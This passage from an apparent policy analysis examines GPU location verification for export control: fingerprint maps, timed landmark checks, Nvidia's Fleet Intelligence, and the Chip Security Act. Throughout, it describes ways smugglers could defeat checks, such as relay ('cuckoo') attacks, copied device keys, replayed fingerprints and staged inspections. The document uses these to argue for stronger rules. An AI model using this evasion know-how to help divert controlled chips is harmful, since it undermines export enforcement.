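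The map reveals the type of GPU quite well. The H200's processor units fall into two groups of 66 and the B200's into two groups of 74, while the older V100 shows no such split. The evidence that the map can identify an individual GPU is weaker. Alpay and Alpay told two GPUs apart without error, but the two were different models, with 170 and 188 processor units. For GPUs of the same model, they rely on earlier research. Alpay and Başaran separated two L40s perfectly, but that is a very small sample.

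To check location, Alpay and Alpay use a "falsification test", which rejects a claimed location if it lies outside any landmark's circle. They tried this on the machine in Sofia, with decoy locations around the world. New York, for instance, lay 3,158 km outside one of the circles. They report rejecting 9 of 11 decoys, but the 11 places they list include Sofia itself, so the test rejected 9 of 10 decoys, all except Reykjavik.

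With many more landmarks, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and a V100 within 270 km, and rejected all 11 decoys both times. Most of the decoys in the Sofia test were on other continents. An export verifier would need a harder test, with the nearest restricted territory as a decoy.

### Which machine the landmarks timed

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a relay could defeat a check based only on timing, but argue that the fingerprint "closes that gap" because a proxy can't reproduce the registered GPU's map. That doesn't follow, because the timed reply doesn't contain the map. The landmarks timed connections to an open port on the rented machine, and an operating system normally accepts such connections without involving the GPU. The GPU produced its map separately.

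The certificate then joins the two results with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash shows that the results haven't changed since they were combined, but not that they came from the same place. It therefore doesn't stop a cuckoo attack in which a host in Tokyo answers the landmarks while the genuine GPU in Shanghai supplies the map.

The map helps against a provider that quietly substitutes another GPU. But Alpay and Alpay don't describe a seed chosen by the verifier, so a provider might be able to resubmit an old map it had saved.

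Research on distance bounding had already found that the fingerprint must be part of the timed exchange. *Distance Bounding based on PUF* (Igier and Vaudenay, 2016) points out that an earlier protocol used its PUF only outside the timed rounds, so a distant prover could cheat by giving a helper near the verifier everything needed for those rounds. The paper also breaks a protocol that used the PUF in the timed rounds but sent the challenge one bit at a time. The distant prover could work out the answers to both possible next bits and send them ahead. In the paper's example, a prover 120 m away passed a check meant to accept only provers within 3 m. A landmark can avoid this attack by sending the whole seed at once.

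Igier and Vaudenay's design assumes a PUF that responds almost instantly, and the GPU programs are far slower than that. The masked reply suggested for the H100 can't make up for the slow response because it needs a signature afterwards, and a GPU without a key can't sign.

### Using a key and a fingerprint together

A fingerprint should be much harder to copy than a signing key, but at 2.9 seconds a run it is currently too slow for the tight distance bound that signing should allow. A verifier could time the signature and ask for the fingerprint separately, without a strict time limit. However, an owner with a copied key could still pass by signing in Tokyo and fetching the fingerprint from the chip in Shanghai.

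That would at least force the owner to keep the distant GPU connected and ready to answer, instead of hiding it. The fingerprint is more useful to an inspector who has the GPU on a test bench, where a few seconds don't matter. It could show the inspector whether the GPU is the one in the register, even if a server elsewhere holds a copy of its key.

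## Nvidia's fleet software and the Chip Security Act

Physical fingerprints are still at the research stage, but Nvidia's GPU monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, already runs a simpler location check in data centers. Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require some means of detecting diversion for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. How well either would expose a relay depends on technical details that are not yet settled.

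### What Fleet Intelligence collects

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" to help data center operators track power use, overheating and errors across their GPUs. TechInformed, summarising a Reuters report, adds that the software would estimate a GPU's location from telemetry (operating data the machine sends) and from the time the machine takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

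The service became generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each host computer, and the agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia publishes the agent's code and describes two functions, telemetry collection and attestation. The telemetry covers the GPU's power, temperature, clock speed and workload, and the host's processor, disks and network. According to Converge Digest (2026), the agent is read-only, and attestation works on Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation but not on Hopper GPUs such as the H100.

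Attestation is much stronger evidence than telemetry because the GPU signs it with the device key, whereas whoever runs the host could change the telemetry. Nvidia also lets customers view their GPUs by "compute zone", such as all the machines enrolled at one physical or cloud location. This label presumably records where the customer enrolled the machines, so a verifier could compare it with the timing results but shouldn't count it as a measurement of location.

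### From opt-in to required

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which buy its GPUs and rent out the computing power. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join a monitoring program to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

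Requiring the software matters because smugglers were unlikely to opt in. Even 100,000 GPUs is a small number compared with the more than 450,000 chips estimated to have reached China in 2024 and 2025. Under the new requirement, a neocloud whose GPUs stop reporting will need to explain why. But the requirement may not cover a company that buys GPUs for its own use, like the Japanese company in IAPS's example.

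### Which relays Nvidia would notice

Suppose Nvidia has a server in Tokyo, and someone moves a GPU and its host together from Tokyo to Shanghai. The agent keeps running and connects through a proxy in Tokyo. If Nvidia's server sends a fresh number and times the agent's answer, the answer takes at least 17.6 ms, so the delay reveals the move even though the GPU signed nothing. In practice, a buyer in Shanghai has little reason to run the agent, so Nvidia would more often see the machine stop reporting.

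The check is much weaker if the host stays in Tokyo, because the agent could then answer within a millisecond and fetch the GPU's attestation from Shanghai, as in the cuckoo attack. To detect this relay, Nvidia would have to time a reply that only the GPU can give. In public descriptions, timing and attestation are separate functions, and it is unclear from them whether any timed reply carries the GPU's signature. The independent H100 demonstration doesn't establish how Nvidia's service works.

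It also matters whether the agent or Nvidia's server measures the delay. If the agent does, Nvidia has to trust a program on the owner's computer. Since the agent's code is public, outside researchers could probably find out what the GPU signs and which machine does the timing. Someone should do that before regulators treat the result as proof of location.

Even with a properly timed signature, the check would not detect a copied device key, or a relay over a private line short enough to fit within the time limit. The maximum length of that line depends partly on where Nvidia's servers are. A single server in Singapore would provide very little information about the location of a chip in Tokyo.

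### The Act in the defense bill

The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026, and on June 28 Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) cited sources who expected the Senate's defense bill to include the Act too, along with two other chip bills. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the Chinese government's objection that week.

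Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law. As of December 4, it had not yet become law, and negotiators were expected to release the final text within days.

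The provisions below come from the June version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, and may change. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. Avellar quotes a narrower wording, under which the chips would need "mechanisms that implement location verification". The June text makes a location check only one of several options:

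| Permitted mechanism | Would it expose a chip behind a relay? |
|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | Yes, if the auditor tests the GPUs and the owner can't bring them back in time |
| Periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another approved entity | Only if that entity really knows where the chips are |
| Ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server | Only if the GPU itself must answer and the time limit is tight |
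| Other mechanisms that Commerce approves | Depends on the mechanism |

In the second row, "attestation" means that a company confirms that all its chips are accounted for, and it doesn't involve cryptography. For US-headquartered companies, the text adds a condition of continuous, secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A relay doesn't affect this kind of attestation, which is only as reliable as the company's records and honesty.

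Commerce may choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept a statement from a large American cloud company in Germany but require timed checks and audits from a new reseller in Malaysia. After notifying Congress, it may also waive the requirements altogether if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness and it meets further conditions.

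### Deadlines

If the Act became law on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to meet these dates:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement for exported chips | One year | December 31, 2027 |
| First assessment of possible improvements | Two years | December 31, 2028 |
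| Requirement for improvements from that assessment, if any | Two more years | December 31, 2030 |

Rehman (2026) complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that these periods are far too long, noting that the original bill gave Commerce 180 days for the main requirement. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the dates support the complaint. Rehman also points out that Commerce can act before the deadlines.

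### No standard for relays

The June text sets no time limit, required precision or rule about where the signing key must be, and it doesn't mention relays. The ping-based option requires only "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms" and a trusted landmark. A session key in the host's memory could arguably meet that description, but the host could then answer pings for a GPU in another country.

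There is a decent argument that Commerce should reject such a design anyway. The Act requires the mechanism to verify whether a covered product has moved, and it doesn't count ordinary CPUs as covered products. A ping that only the host's CPU answers therefore locates a part that the Act doesn't cover. Commerce could settle the matter in its final rule by requiring the GPU to produce every timed reply, the landmark to do the timing, and the time limit to be calculated from the distance to the nearest destination of concern.

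Stronger hardware is less likely, because the text specifies that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. The 5G radio of Rajaraman and colleagues and better physical protection for the device key would both need such changes, but new firmware that signs timed challenges would not. The initial requirement also refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law, which probably leaves out fingerprints for now.

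The later assessments cover evasion in more detail. Commerce would have to examine how easily someone could manipulate the anti-tampering methods under review, and estimate what it would cost to circumvent them at scale. Such an estimate for copying device keys would be very useful. But the first assessment could arrive as late as the end of 2028, a year after the first mechanisms go into use.

### Reporting diversion or tampering

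The version that the House committee passed in March required the final rule to include a duty to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that enforces export controls, but under Huizenga's June text the rule "may include" one. If Commerce includes the duty, companies would report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. They would also report evidence of tampering, including attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism.

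This is a sensible trigger for a timed check, because a slow reply rarely proves diversion but often fails to rule it out. But the number of false reports depends heavily on what Commerce counts as a failure. Suppose 100,000 GPUs each answer one challenge a day, and one honest reply in a thousand is late. If every late reply led to a report, BIS would receive about 100 false reports a day. If a report required three late replies in a row, and the delays were independent, it would receive about one every 27 years. Congestion lasting several days would produce far more false reports, but BIS could probably handle them.

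If an honest chip's route is always too slow, "repair" might mean adding a landmark nearby, and the chip's owner and exporter may both be unable to do that.

### The dispute over a mandate

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Foster, the Act's co-sponsor, says Nvidia told him they could be met. A service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so "infeasible" is hard to defend, at least for a basic check. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because no one has yet published a test of relays against real AI chips.

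Nvidia now supports some monitoring itself. At a Senate hearing on December 3, its chief executive presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". But he argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government have to work together (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His argument also counts against leaving location checks entirely to Nvidia, which profits from the customers it would be checking.

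Companies further down the supply chain are worried about delays. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia already faced new compliance requirements under separate rules on remote access, but that he was ready to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval for GPUs.

The Center for AI Safety's central argument for the Act is that location checks would allow more exports while BIS concentrated its limited staff on likely smuggling. It says BIS must currently choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more exports, which let more chips be diverted. The June text requires Commerce's report to Congress to include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

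Avellar argues that imperfect checks can be worthwhile if they make evasion more expensive. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doesn't expect the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027 to close the gap. With resources this limited, even a check that catches only careless smugglers is useful because it saves inspectors some work.

The cost of a relay depends on its location. A private line between Gdansk and Kaliningrad, shared among thousands of chips, would cost too little per chip to deter anyone. Between Tokyo and Shanghai, no fibre relay can return a signed reply within 10.8 ms at any price, so a smuggler would have to copy keys or find a weakness in the design.

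The two arguments for the Act are also in tension. If Commerce adds an imperfect check to the existing controls, the worst likely outcome is wasted effort and misplaced confidence. If it approves exports to riskier buyers because their chips will pass a check, a successful relay attack does more damage, since some of those chips would otherwise not have been exported. The technical standard should therefore be stricter wherever passing the check leads to a looser licence.

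According to Voltgrid News, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team rated timed checks favourably, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would be enough to tell Gdansk from Russia. A round trip over that distance in fibre takes about 0.32 ms, but the fastest wired reply in Alpay and Alpay's test took more than twice as long. An accuracy figure for honest chips also doesn't show how far away a chip behind a relay could be.

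### After a failed or missing check

Avellar proposes a layered scheme in which timing checks run continuously, remote inspections periodically confirm the results, and inspectors visit sites that are high-risk or where something looks wrong. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out most of the checks, though no accreditation system exists yet.

A chip may fail to reply for innocent reasons, so the verifier can give the owner a deadline to reconnect it. If the chip still doesn't reply by then, the verifier can treat the check as failed, because otherwise a smuggler could avoid failing by not responding.

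If the chip still fails after repeated attempts, a remote walkthrough is a fairly cheap next step. Staff carry a camera through the data center while an auditor tells them where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor also asks them to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code, to expose prerecorded or AI-generated video. Where fixed cameras are practical, Avellar suggests using ones that have their own cryptographic identity and placing each in view of another.

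Video can also be relayed, so a walkthrough is better evidence that the chips exist than of which country they are in. Staff in Shanghai could show an auditor real GPUs while claiming to be in Tokyo. The scheme calls for location data in the video signal and a view of the building from outside, but the operator might be able to fake both.

Asking the owner to return particular chips gives stronger evidence of their location, because the owner has only a day or two to ship them. Avellar recommends requiring an established courier and lending the owner replacement chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs already replaces about 45 a year, so the added burden of returning 30 seems small.

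On-site inspection remains the strongest option, but an owner can stage it. In the March 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that one defendant installed replicas and also posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar therefore advises inspectors to check the identities of the people who meet them and to look for signs of tampering on the serial-number labels. The best confirmation is a cryptographic attestation from a chip switched on in front of the inspector.

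Inspectors should also visit some sites that have never failed a check. A smuggler with copied keys or a short private line produces no anomalies, so inspections triggered only by slow replies would miss the smuggler's site. Rehman similarly objects that the Act's "periodic" audits could follow a predictable schedule. The June text does not prevent Commerce from requiring random visits instead.

A register would help decide where to send inspectors. The June text allows Commerce to record each exported chip's location and current user, but doesn't require it. Without a register, inspectors might not know which chips should be at a site. Even a complete scheme can only check declared chips. Avellar recalls that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program before the early 1990s because they relied heavily on inspecting facilities. They later began using much broader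 information about each country, and export enforcement would similarly need shipping records, company ownership data and ordinary investigation.

### Remote customers

A chip in Tokyo can pass every location check while a company in Shanghai rents it and uses it over the internet. The checks measure the round-trip time between the landmark and the GPU, which doesn't depend on where the customer is. For a customer who only needs computing power, renting is also simpler than moving the chip and hiding it behind a relay.

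A separate US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires overseas data centers to have an American licence if they supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Those already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to comply (Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia also reportedly requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any GPUs.

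Fleet Intelligence could show that a GPU in Tokyo is busy, but its workload figures don't identify the customer. Avellar suggests auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers allocate to each customer and comparing the stated use with the customer's line of business. A shell company could still rent capacity on someone else's behalf, so the auditor would have to find out who owns the company, which a timed challenge can't reveal.
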